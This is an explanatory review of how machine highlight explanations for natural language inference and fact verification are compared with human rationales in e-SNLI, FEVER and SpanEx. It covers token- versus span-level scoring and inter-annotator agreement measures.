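# Agreement between machine explanations and human rationales on SNLI and FEVER: scoring by token and by span

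## What is compared when a machine's explanation is set against a person's

A highlight explanation marks the parts of an input text that mattered for a language model's prediction. Researchers extract highlights because a text classifier returns only a label, which doesn't show which words produced it. To evaluate highlights, researchers often measure how much they overlap with a human rationale, which is the set of words or phrases that a person marked as the reason for the label.

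The comparison is harder when the model must judge two texts against each other, because the reason for a label may be a link between a phrase in one text and a phrase in the other. Most work on this case uses two English datasets, SNLI and FEVER. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, chose them because they knew of no others in which people had annotated such links.

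### Two tasks about pairs of texts

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must accept the hypothesis. It contradicts the hypothesis if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the pair is neutral. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, contains 570,152 such pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how they were collected. Crowd workers saw photo captions, which served as the premises, without the photos. Each worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true example, puppies chasing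 a stick as the possible one, and pets sitting on a couch as the false one.

The couch caption is false only because both captions describe the same photo. Otherwise, dogs could be running through a field while other pets sat on a couch somewhere else. Bowman and colleagues introduced the shared scene because earlier datasets had left open whether two sentences described the same event. One annotator could label a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic a contradiction, while another could label the pair neutral. Many SNLI labels therefore depend partly on a convention of the dataset, which no highlight can mark because it appears in neither sentence.

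FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) has claims and evidence in place of hypotheses and premises. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for instance by negating them, swapping one entity for another or making them more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA is supported, because one Wikipedia sentence locates the riots in Los Angeles County and another identifies that county as the most populous. The annotators had to set aside their own knowledge and judge cautiously. "Shakira is Canadian" does not count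 as refuted by a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

The full FEVER task, unlike SNLI, includes searching Wikipedia for evidence. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) drop the search and give the model the evidence sentences that FEVER's annotators recorded. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no such sentences, so they use a retrieval system to find text similar to the claim. The task then has the same form as natural language inference, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The label "supports" corresponds to entailment, "refutes" to contradiction, and "not enough information" to neutral.

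### Why the reason lies between the texts

Ray Choudhury and colleagues explain their approach with a short example. The premise is "Two women are running", the hypothesis is "Two men are walking", and the label is contradiction. No single word is a reason for that label. "Walking" counts towards contradiction only because the premise has "running", and "men" only because the premise has "women". If the premise described two men out for a stroll, "walking" would help to establish entailment.

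The other labels also depend on relations. The same premise entails "Two people are moving", since women are people and running is a way of moving. It is neutral toward "Two women are running from a dog", since nothing in the premise corresponds to the dog. Ray Choudhury and colleagues draw on natural logic, a calculus by MacCartney and Manning that infers a label from relations between phrases without translating whole sentences into formal logic. In a contradiction, at least one phrase in the hypothesis must oppose a phrase in the premise. In an entailment, each phrase in the hypothesis must correspond to a phrase in the premise that means the same or something more specific. For example, workers who joined for a French dinner joined for a dinner. If the premise and hypothesis are swapped, the pair becomes neutral, because a dinner need not be French.

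A trained model may predict the correct label without using what makes it correct. Gururangan and colleagues, cited in *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the dataset that added human highlights to SNLI, found that a model that never sees the premise still gets 67% of SNLI's test labels right. It can do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use different words for different labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradicting hypotheses, and "outdoors" occurs mostly in entailed ones. Such a model uses no relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so an explanation that showed one would misdescribe the model.

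### What the machine marks and what the person marks

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets with human explanations, defines highlights as subsets of the input (words, phrases or sentences) that explain a prediction. Some methods return a mask that includes or excludes each word. Others give every piece of the input an importance score, which yields a ranking. The annotators of SNLI and FEVER gave no scores, so the comparison is often between a machine's ranked list and a person's unranked set.

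The literature often uses "rationale" for both machine and human explanations. According to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, the term comes from earlier work in which people justified their own annotations. They argue against applying it to machine explanations because doing so attributes to the model's selection a human-like intent it may not have.

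A more practical reason to distinguish the words is that they can concern different labels. Annotators for e-SNLI, and for the dataset of span pairs that Ray Choudhury and colleagues collected, saw the correct label and marked what justified it, whereas a highlight explanation concerns whatever label the model predicted, right or wrong. Suppose a model labels the pair about the women and the men as entailment. A good highlight explanation would show the source of the mistake, perhaps the word "Two" in both sentences, while the human rationale would still justify contradiction, so low overlap between them would be desirable.

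### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier authors had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component that learned from human-written reasons to write out reasons for the model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to convince people, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg then imagine a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful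 explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an implausible one would at least have made the judge cautious.

On SNLI, a faithful explanation can also look implausible. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) examine attention weights, the numbers that give some words more influence than others in a neural network. They point out that if a model exploits SNLI's telltale words, attention that reflects its reasoning should look implausible to anyone unaware of the bias in the data. For instance, a model that does not use the premise might label the running example from "men" and "walking" alone. Highlighting only those two words would be faithful, but most readers would find the explanation incomplete.

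Overlap with human rationales measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot check faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one, and that human reference labels pull an evaluation towards what the model should have done. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) likewise treat agreement with annotators as a test of plausibility that leaves open whether the model relied on the marked words. Their benchmark, *ERASER*, has seven datasets with human rationales, including versions of SNLI and FEVER. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, a 2025 paper on a method for finding highlights, treats similarity to human rationales as possibly desirable even where it departs from the network's own reasoning.

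If plausibility is a matter of what convinces people, the obvious test is to show them explanations and ask. Researchers often measure overlap with human annotations instead, mainly because of cost. A user study covers only the explanations its participants saw, so a new method needs a new study, whereas a dataset annotated once can be used to score any number of methods. Nguyen and colleagues add that user studies are expensive and hardly yield a criterion for training a model to give better explanations. Sun and colleagues also value the consistency of automatic scores, since human ratings vary and published user studies have reached conflicting results. Annotated datasets were also already available, as researchers had been collecting human justifications for use as extra training data too. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets of human explanations, more than twenty of them with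 highlights.

Researchers now routinely measure an explanation's plausibility by its agreement with human rationales. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods, lists three measures of "plausibility", all of which compute overlap with human rationales. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, interprets higher token overlap as greater plausibility. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is more cautious and calls agreement with annotators a commonly used proxy. Computing the score doesn't test the assumption behind this proxy, which is that people find a machine's highlights more convincing the more those highlights resemble what other people marked when justifying the correct label.

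### Tokens, pairs and spans

A token is a word or piece of a word, the smallest unit the model reads, and a span is an unbroken run of tokens, such as a phrase. A contrast between "token-level" and "span-level" agreement may refer to the unit of explanation (whether the explanation consists of tokens or spans) or to the unit of scoring (whether matches with the human rationale are counted by token or by span).

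Sun and colleagues compare explanations built from three different units. A token explanation gives an importance score to each single token. A token-pair explanation scores pairs of tokens, and a span-pair explanation scores pairs of spans, with one member of each pair coming from each text. For the running example, an ideal method of each kind would put these pieces at the top of its list:

| Unit of explanation | Top-ranked pieces |
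|---|---|
| Tokens | "women"; "men"; "running"; "walking" |
| Token pairs | "women" with "men"; "running" with "walking" |
| Span pairs | "Two women" with "Two men"; "are running" with "are walking" |

With a token explanation, the reader has to work out which word opposes which. This is easy in four-word sentences but harder on FEVER, as Sun illustrates with the claim about the Rodney King riots. A token explanation might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A token-pair explanation might link "USA" with "California", which correctly connects a country with one of its states but hardly explains why the claim holds. A span-pair explanation can link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which makes the reason clear.

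Sun and colleagues score pairs in two ways. At the token level, they split the pairs in both the explanation and the human rationale into tokens, pool the tokens from each, and compare the two pools. At the interaction level, they compare the explanation's pairs with the rationale's pairs. Token explanations contain no pairs, so all three kinds of explanation can be compared only at the token level.

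Suppose an annotator links "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", but a faulty method links "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men". Both of the method's links are wrong, so interaction-level agreement is zero. Token-level agreement is still perfect, because the pooled tokens are identical. A good token-level score for an explanation made of pairs is therefore no evidence that the pairs are right.

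Scores for individual words can also be grouped into spans. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) keeps the words that score above a threshold, treats each run of consecutive kept words as a span, and compares these spans with the annotators' spans. If "Two", "women" and "running" are kept from the example premise, the spans are "Two women" and "running". A method that scores only single words can therefore receive a "span-level" result. These spans are not paired with spans in the other text, so the result does not measure whether the method found the contradiction between "women" and "men".

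The units also differ in how much text they cover. In the table, the top pieces of the token, token-pair and span-pair explanations contain one, two and four words respectively. Two span pairs are enough to highlight all eight words of the example. This matches the rationale perfectly at the token level if the annotator marked whole phrases, but half of the highlighted words are surplus if the annotator marked only "women", "men", "running" and "walking". Sun and colleagues therefore equalise the number of tokens before comparing different kinds of explanation.

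## What annotators marked on SNLI and FEVER

SNLI has two sets of human rationales. Crowd workers highlighted single words for e-SNLI, and trained annotators linked phrases between the premise and hypothesis for SpanEx (Ray Choudhury et al., 2023). FEVER's original annotators marked whole sentences as evidence, and SpanEx later added links between phrases. Because the annotators followed different instructions, an explanation that closely matches one set of rationales can score poorly against another.

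### Highlighted words in e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues mainly wanted written explanations, and used highlighting to help get good ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then used at least half of those words in a sentence justifying it. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", labelled as a contradiction, the worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Camburu and colleagues released the highlights with the dataset and suggested that others could use them to evaluate explanation methods.

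The rules for highlighting depended on the label:

- **Entailment:** at least one word in the premise.
- **Contradiction:** at least one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis.
- **Neutral:** words in the hypothesis only.

Camburu and colleagues restricted highlights on neutral examples to the hypothesis to stress that the relation runs in one direction and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. The resulting highlights cannot justify the label by themselves. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example in which the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts and the hypothesis describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The highlight is "man running on the sidewalk", and those words alone don't show that the example is neutral. The restriction also lowers the scores of explanations made of pairs. Each pair includes something from the premise, so on every neutral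 example at least one token per pair counts as an error against e-SNLI.

Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and skip anything that the two sentences share word for word. For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise. For neutral and contradictory pairs, they were encouraged to give all the reasons, but one was enough. DeYoung and colleagues nevertheless list e-SNLI among the datasets whose rationales are more or less comprehensive, meaning that annotators marked all the supporting evidence. That is doubtful for any pair with several reasons for its label. "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking" in two ways, and a worker who highlighted only "women" and "men" would have met the requirements. A machine explanation that highlighted only "running" and "walking" would then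 score zero, although it shows an equally good reason.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) argue in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* that the advice to skip shared words makes some of the annotations unconvincing. They also found that training a model's attention to match e-SNLI's highlights lowered its accuracy at the task, which they blame on the instructions. The advice is hard to follow for some pairs. In one of their examples, every word of the hypothesis "Two children are on a rug" except "are" also occurs in the premise. Camburu and colleagues had also noticed that many entailed hypotheses are nearly a subset of the premise, and that workers tended simply to repeat them.

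6,325 workers took part. Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation and test pair has three. DeYoung and colleagues counted about two unbroken runs of highlighted text per training pair, averaging 1.8 tokens each, so a typical rationale has around four tokens. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations and found an error rate of 9.6% overall but 19.6% for entailment, partly because workers who had several things to justify often mentioned only one. The grades cover only the written explanations, but a worker who wrote about one reason out of three probably didn't highlight the other two.

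### Evidence sentences in FEVER

FEVER's annotators chose the label themselves. Thorne and colleagues told them to consider whether someone who had only the selected sentences would have strong reason to believe the claim true, or stronger reason to believe it false. The annotators read the introductions of relevant Wikipedia pages and selected whole sentences as evidence. This was precise enough for FEVER's purpose, since a system has to return evidence sentences along with its label, but it gives little information about which words mattered. For example, "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The refutation depends mostly on the word "Hawaiian", but the annotation marks "oldest" equally.

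DeYoung and colleagues turned these sentences into rationales for the ERASER benchmark. They removed claims labelled "not enough information", which have no evidence, and claims whose support came from more than one document. The model receives a document averaging about 327 tokens, and the rationale is the evidence within it, in passages that average 31 tokens in the training set. A token-level score on this version of FEVER therefore mostly measures whether a system found the right sentence. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports a token-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 85.1 for a model that selects a single sentence and doesn't rank the words inside it. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) argues that human rationales in fact checking show where the necessary information is, and that finding it is more a precondition for a correct prediction than a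 sign of plausibility.

Sentence-level evidence is useless as a rationale when the model receives only the evidence sentences alongside the claim, as in Ray Choudhury and colleagues' version of the task. The rationale would include every word of the evidence and none of the claim.

Word-level annotations came later and covered few claims. *ProoFVer* (2021) presents a system that verifies claims by constructing proofs in natural logic. It uses human rationales for 300 FEVER claims and counts only evidence words that do not appear in the claim. Climate-FEVER, a separate dataset of 1,535 claims about climate change, was published without token-level rationales. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes a new annotation study to supply them for 102 of those claims.

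### Linked phrases in SpanEx

SpanEx contains 3,865 examples from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, divided fairly evenly among the three labels. Ray Choudhury and colleagues hired three professional annotators, who practised on 200 examples from each dataset and had two feedback sessions before starting. All three annotated every example with the correct label visible.

The annotators first looked for high-level spans, the longest phrases that make sense by themselves, are shorter than the whole text, and stand in a definite relation to a phrase in the other text. They then looked inside each linked pair for low-level spans, the smallest meaningful pieces that still stand in such a relation. In the running example, "Two women" and "Two men" are high-level spans, while "women" and "men" are low-level ones.

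Every link has one of three types. Synonyms denote the same thing, as "two young children" and "two kids" do. Antonyms denote opposites, loosely defined to include pairs such as "one tan girl" and "a boy". A hypernym is the more general of two phrases, such as "a couple" when paired with "two married people". For hypernyms, the annotators also recorded which text contained the more general phrase. The label determined which links an example had to have. In line with natural logic, every part of an entailed hypothesis had to be linked to a synonym or a more specific phrase in the premise, and a contradiction needed at least one antonym, which could appear under no other label. A neutral example needed at least one hypothesis phrase that was more specific than its counterpart in the premise or had no counterpart. Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied the same rules to FEVER and returned examples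 for correction if they broke the rules. The table gives the average length of the linked spans in tokens.

| Relation | Low-level, SNLI | Low-level, FEVER | High-level, SNLI | High-level, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Premise phrase more general | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Hypothesis phrase more general | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Antonym | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

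Low-level spans are nearly always single words. The high-level antonyms on FEVER are six or seven tokens long, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the long FEVER spans contain much extraneous material.

Some of the annotation in SpanEx is automatic. To reduce the workload, annotators left identical words unlinked at the low level, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues added those links by program, as synonyms, except where both spans consisted only of stopwords (very common words such as "the"). They also recorded every span that an annotator had left unlinked as a "dangler". At the low level, the SNLI part has 10,887 links made by hand and 17,872 made by program, and the FEVER part has 5,822 and 37,109. Identical words, which Camburu and colleagues advised their workers to ignore, thus account for 62% of the low-level links on SNLI and 86% on FEVER. Anyone who scores explanations against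 SpanEx has to decide whether to keep these links, because with them a method can do well on FEVER by pairing each word of the claim with the same word in the evidence, whatever the label.

In FEVER, the evidence begins with the title of its Wikipedia page. Annotators linked a name in the claim to the title and to each mention in the text, including pronouns, so one phrase can have several correct partners. Ray Choudhury and colleagues dropped the 16.8% of FEVER examples that need more than one evidence sentence, such as the claim about the Rodney King riots, because explaining them would require links among the evidence sentences themselves. Agreement measured on SpanEx therefore excludes the FEVER examples that take the most reasoning steps.

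### The same pair under both designs

Suppose an e-SNLI worker marked only "women" and "men" in the running example, and SpanEx's annotators linked both oppositions. The table compares three possible explanations with the resulting references, excluding the automatic links. Precision is the share of the explanation's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the explanation.

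| Explanation | e-SNLI: "women", "men" | SpanEx, low-level: four words | SpanEx, high-level: all eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women", "men" | precision 100%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 50% | precision 100%, recall 25% |
| "running", "walking" | precision 0%, recall 0% | precision 100%, recall 50% | precision 100%, recall 25% |
| all eight words | precision 25%, recall 100% | precision 50%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 100% |

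An explanation that highlights every word has a precision of only 25% against e-SNLI but matches SpanEx's high-level spans perfectly. Scoring against SpanEx therefore favours methods that return whole phrases, while scoring against a sparse e-SNLI rationale favours methods that pick out a few words.

Neutral pairs differ even more. Take the hypothesis "Two women are running from a dog", with the same premise as before. An e-SNLI worker can mark only words in the hypothesis and would presumably choose "dog" or "from a dog". In SpanEx, the high-level annotation can link "are running" to the more specific "are running from a dog". At the low level, however, annotators following the guidelines leave added details unmarked, so "dog", the word that decides the label, appears in none of the low-level links.

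The choice of human reference affects the main comparison of explanation types. For the same 3,865 SNLI examples, Sun and colleagues list e-SNLI as the source of human token explanations and SpanEx as the source of human pairs. If they scored token explanations against e-SNLI and the tokens of pair explanations against SpanEx, part of any gap between the scores would come from the difference in references. For FEVER, no human token explanations were available at the scale they needed, so they extracted tokens from SpanEx's token pairs, which they call an approximation. A reference built this way leaves out any word that annotators didn't pair with another.

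FEVER claims are usually labelled "not enough information" because something in the claim is absent from the evidence, which a list of pairs cannot record. Among these claims, SpanEx has 4,082 high-level spans in the claim with no counterpart in the evidence, and only 554 links in which the claim's phrase is the more specific one. The corresponding figures for neutral SNLI pairs are 1,903 and 2,526.

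### How far the instructions shape the reference

e-SNLI and SpanEx differ in their annotators and interfaces as well as their instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, ran a controlled experiment. They took 100 movie-review sentences and 100 common-sense questions, showed crowd workers the correct answer, and asked them to mark the important words under seven different sets of instructions.

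Examples and precise definitions had a consistent effect, but small changes of wording, such as asking for "parts" instead of "words", did not. When workers had to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer, they marked 21% of the words in the movie reviews. When they saw example annotations that covered complete phrases, they marked 45%, and the share of stopwords among the marked words rose from 10% to 28%.

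The choice of instructions also changed which explanation method scored highest. On the movie reviews, Chiang and Lee scored the same explanations from five methods against both sets of rationales. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Integrated Gradients, which scores words by the gradients of the model's output, had the highest kappa, 0.47, against the rationales from the removal instruction. Against the phrase-style rationales it fell to 0.34, behind two other gradient methods at 0.41.

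Neither of Chiang and Lee's tasks involves comparing two texts, and the pattern was less clear on the common-sense questions, where their model was right less than half the time. But the removal instruction differs from the phrase examples in much the same way as e-SNLI's few essential words differ from SpanEx's high-level spans, so a similar change of ranking on SNLI would not be surprising. Chiang and Lee also point out that e-SNLI and FEVER were published with detailed instructions but without the annotators' qualifications or pay. In their own trials, about 17% of the common-sense annotations from the least restricted group of workers had no words marked.

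### When the model predicts another label

Showing annotators the label keeps their rationales consistent with it. Someone who pictures the two women and the two men in separate scenes might well call the running example neutral, but will mark the opposed words once told that it is a contradiction. SpanEx's annotators justified labels they were given and didn't have to decide on them, although Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe SpanEx as a record of how people decide.

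The models that Sun and colleagues explain have F1 scores of 85% to 89% on the test sets, so between one prediction in ten and one in seven is wrong. Their agreement score also averages over these errors, where low agreement is desirable. Whether agreement is low can depend on whether the reference is e-SNLI or SpanEx. Suppose the model wrongly predicts entailment in the running example, and a faithful explanation highlights only "Two". The explanation scores zero against an e-SNLI worker who followed the advice to skip shared words. Against SpanEx's high-level spans, it has perfect precision even though "Two" misled the model, because the word is part of both "Two women" and "Two men".

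Researchers could avoid the problem by scoring only the examples the model labels correctly, but this might discard many more examples than the model's overall results suggest. Two of the six models that Ray Choudhury and colleagues trained had F1 scores of 86.2% and 87.2% on the full test data, but only 68.9% and 46.8% on the examples annotators had marked.

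## How far annotators agree with one another

Suppose three annotators justify the label in the recurring example, where "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking". All three mark "women" and "men". One also marks "running", another marks "walking", and the third marks "Two" in the premise. Any two annotators then share two of the four words they marked between them. A method that returned the first annotator's words would therefore get a perfect score against that annotator but only half the overlap with the second. This makes a machine's score hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score on the same measure.

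A method can score higher than the human figure. For example, a method that marks only "women" and "men" shares two words out of three with each annotator, which is more than the annotators share with one another. But above the human figure, a higher score may only show that the method follows the habits of whoever made the reference.

### Three measures of agreement

The fraction in the example is called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of words that both people marked by the number that at least one of them marked:

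IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoU does not correct for chance agreement, so two annotators who each mark most of a short sentence will get a high score even if they have different reasons.

Fleiss' kappa does allow for chance. It applies when a fixed number of annotators sort items into categories:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the items. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the annotators chose at random, using each category as often as they did overall. It equals the sum of the squared category shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa has the same form but compares two annotators.

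Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works when items have different numbers of annotators, and it can give some disagreements less weight than others.

### Agreement on highlighted words

For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues report a token-level F1 of 0.799 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.743 over 9,807 examples. They compared each of the three annotators with a majority vote that included that annotator's own choices, which makes agreement look higher than it is between individuals. In the example above, the majority vote is "women" and "men", and each annotator has an F1 of 0.80 against it but only 0.67 against another annotator.

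For FEVER, members of the team annotated 24 documents and compared their annotations with the existing rationales, obtaining an F1 of 0.871 and a kappa of 0.854. Those rationales are whole sentences, so the scores show that people find the same evidence, but not whether they would pick the same words within it.

*LITEX* (2025), a study of the different reasons people give for the same SNLI label, checks e-SNLI's highlights more directly. Two new annotators were given 201 items, each with a premise, a hypothesis, the correct label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their IoU with each other was 0.889, but their IoU with the original highlights was 0.659 and 0.712.

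The first figure measures how consistently two people can locate a stated reason in the text. It is little help in judging whether people choose the same reason, because the explanation had already given them one. The other two figures are more informative about e-SNLI, because they show that even people who know the reason an annotator gave don't fully recover the words that annotator marked. e-SNLI's rules, such as the ban on marking the premise of a neutral pair, may explain part of the gap if the new annotators worked without them. For a single example, an IoU of 0.659 corresponds to an F1 of 0.79, and 0.712 to 0.83. A method with an F1 of about 0.8 against one annotator's highlights would therefore do roughly as well as a person who had read that annotator's explanation.

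### Agreement on linked phrases

The same three people annotated every example in SpanEx, so their agreement can be examined more closely. Ray Choudhury and colleagues counted how many annotators made each link, excluding links that their program added. Under exact matching, two links counted as the same only if both spans were identical, so "are running" did not match "running". Under relaxed matching, the links had to share at least one token on each side. They also computed Fleiss' kappa for the type of relation (synonym, antonym, or one of the two directions of hypernym), using only the links that all three annotators had made.

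| Links | Made by all three, exact | Made by all three, relaxed | Kappa for type (×100), exact | Kappa for type (×100), relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, high-level | 3,225 of 13,164 (24%) | 5,617 of 8,671 (65%) | 84.56 | 72.22 |
| SNLI, low-level | 831 of 7,437 (11%) | 1,334 of 6,834 (20%) | 86.45 | 68.96 |
| FEVER, high-level | 4,730 of 14,188 (33%) | 7,142 of 10,514 (68%) | 70.93 | 74.65 |
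| FEVER, low-level | 589 of 3,957 (15%) | 1,581 of 4,744 (33%) | 91.89 | 87.52 |

For high-level spans, annotators disagree mostly about where a phrase begins and ends. Relaxed matching raises the share of unanimous links from 24% to 65% on SNLI and from 33% to 68% on FEVER. This test is lenient, since two links would match even if they shared only the word "are" on each side, so the exact and relaxed figures are best treated as lower and upper estimates of agreement.

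Differences in span boundaries explain much less of the disagreement at the low level, where spans are nearly always single words. On SNLI, 45% of the low-level links come from only one annotator even under relaxed matching. The relaxed figure for low-level FEVER links is less certain than the others. The total rises from 3,957 to 4,744 under relaxed matching, although looser matching should merge links and reduce their number. This suggests some links are counted more than once.

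When annotators make the same link, they usually agree on its type, partly because the label limited which types they could use. The kappas are hard to compare with one another because 93% of the unanimous high-level links on FEVER are synonyms. Two people choosing at random from that distribution would agree 87% of the time, which leaves little room to do better than chance. The published counts imply that annotators agreed on the type about 96% of the time for both the lowest exact-match kappa in the table (70.93) and the highest (91.89).

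The predominance of synonyms also inflates the FEVER agreement figures, because many synonym links probably join a name in the claim to the same name in the evidence, which leaves little to disagree about. Annotators agree less on the links that decide a label. Every contradiction needs an antonym, but under exact matching all three annotators made only 14% of the high-level antonym links on SNLI (420 of 3,004) and 9% on FEVER (195 of 2,231). An explanation that finds the right opposition in a refuted claim will therefore often miss the exact spans that any given annotator chose.

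Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, measured agreement between annotators on SNLI. Three researchers from their laboratory annotated 100 sentence pairs and could see each pair's label. They matched phrases across the two sentences, classed each match as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and marked the phrases that had no match. Wu and colleagues then scored each annotator's work against another's, as they would score a system's output against the correct answer, and averaged the F1 scores over all pairs of annotators.

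| Class of phrase | F1 (×100) between annotators |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 84.71 |
| Contradiction | 71.01 |
| Neutral | 55.12 |
| No match, in the premise | 82.46 |
| No match, in the hypothesis | 61.80 |

The measure counts the words that both annotators put in the same class and requires some overlap in both sentences. It is lenient because, like token-level agreement, it does not take into account which phrase goes with which. Wu and colleagues describe the agreement as generally high, but that description fits the entailment figure much better than the neutral one. The two lowest scores are for neutral matches and unmatched hypothesis phrases, which make a pair neutral. On MNLI, a dataset like SNLI but with more varied texts, the team stopped scoring neutral phrases, partly because people agreed too little about them.

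These annotators also knew the task well. Wu and colleagues decided against crowd workers because people unfamiliar with the task had agreed poorly in a preliminary trial. Untrained readers may therefore agree less than the annotators in the table did.

### When the label and the highlights come apart

The annotators in all these studies were shown the correct label. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, let annotators choose the label themselves. At least ten annotators labelled each of 122 MNLI pairs, wrote an explanation, and highlighted the words most important to it. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights averaged 0.22. Among annotators who had chosen the same label, it was only slightly higher, between 0.25 and 0.31.

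In one pair, the premise is "There are other reasons that wrecks cause fan excitement" and the hypothesis is "A cause for fan excitement can be wrecks". All the annotators chose entailment, but they highlighted different words. Almost every word of the hypothesis has a counterpart in the premise, so no word stands out as the reason. Agreement was higher for pairs in which the two sentences had the same structure and differed in a word or two.

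In another pair, by contrast, three annotators highlighted exactly the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile", but gave three different labels. The premise calls something a metaphor devised by a manipulator, and the hypothesis says that the manipulator created the simile. One annotator chose entailment, taking metaphors to be a kind of simile. Another chose neutral, thinking that the two were different but that the manipulator could have created both. The third chose contradiction, thinking that a metaphor is not a simile. Their highlights would get full marks when scored against one another, although the annotators disagreed about what the highlighted words show.

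These alphas probably understate agreement on SNLI. Jiang and colleagues took 110 of their 122 pairs from earlier work on disagreement, and MNLI's sentences are more complicated than SNLI's photo captions. The interface also let annotators select text by dragging, and many highlighted whole clauses but discussed only a few of the words in their explanations. On average, the explanations mention 57% of the highlighted words.

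Annotators can also agree on a label and highlight the same words, but for different reasons. In an example from *LITEX*, two annotators who chose the same label both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. To measure how common such differences are, *LITEX* sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI examples into eight types of reasoning. In 61.2% of the examples, the explanations fell into more than one type.

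The explanation types are so fine-grained that two annotators can give different types of explanation and still highlight the same words, so that figure isn't the share of examples where their highlights would differ. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" counts as reasoning about word meaning, while "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict. Both would lead an annotator to mark "tall" and "short".

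*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight types to two datasets in which annotators chose their own labels. Annotators usually chose the same label when they gave the same type of reason, but they often gave different types of reason for the same label. Individuals also had consistent preferences. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, one annotator relied on general knowledge about how the world works in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. If such preferences also affect highlighting, they matter more for SpanEx, where three people annotated all 7,071 examples, than for e-SNLI, which thousands of workers annotated.

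### Errors or other valid reasons

Low agreement could mean that annotators make mistakes, or that an example has several good reasons and each annotator reports some of them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues favour the second reading. They describe the annotators' links as complementary, especially at the low level, and argue that the links together give a fuller set of reasons.

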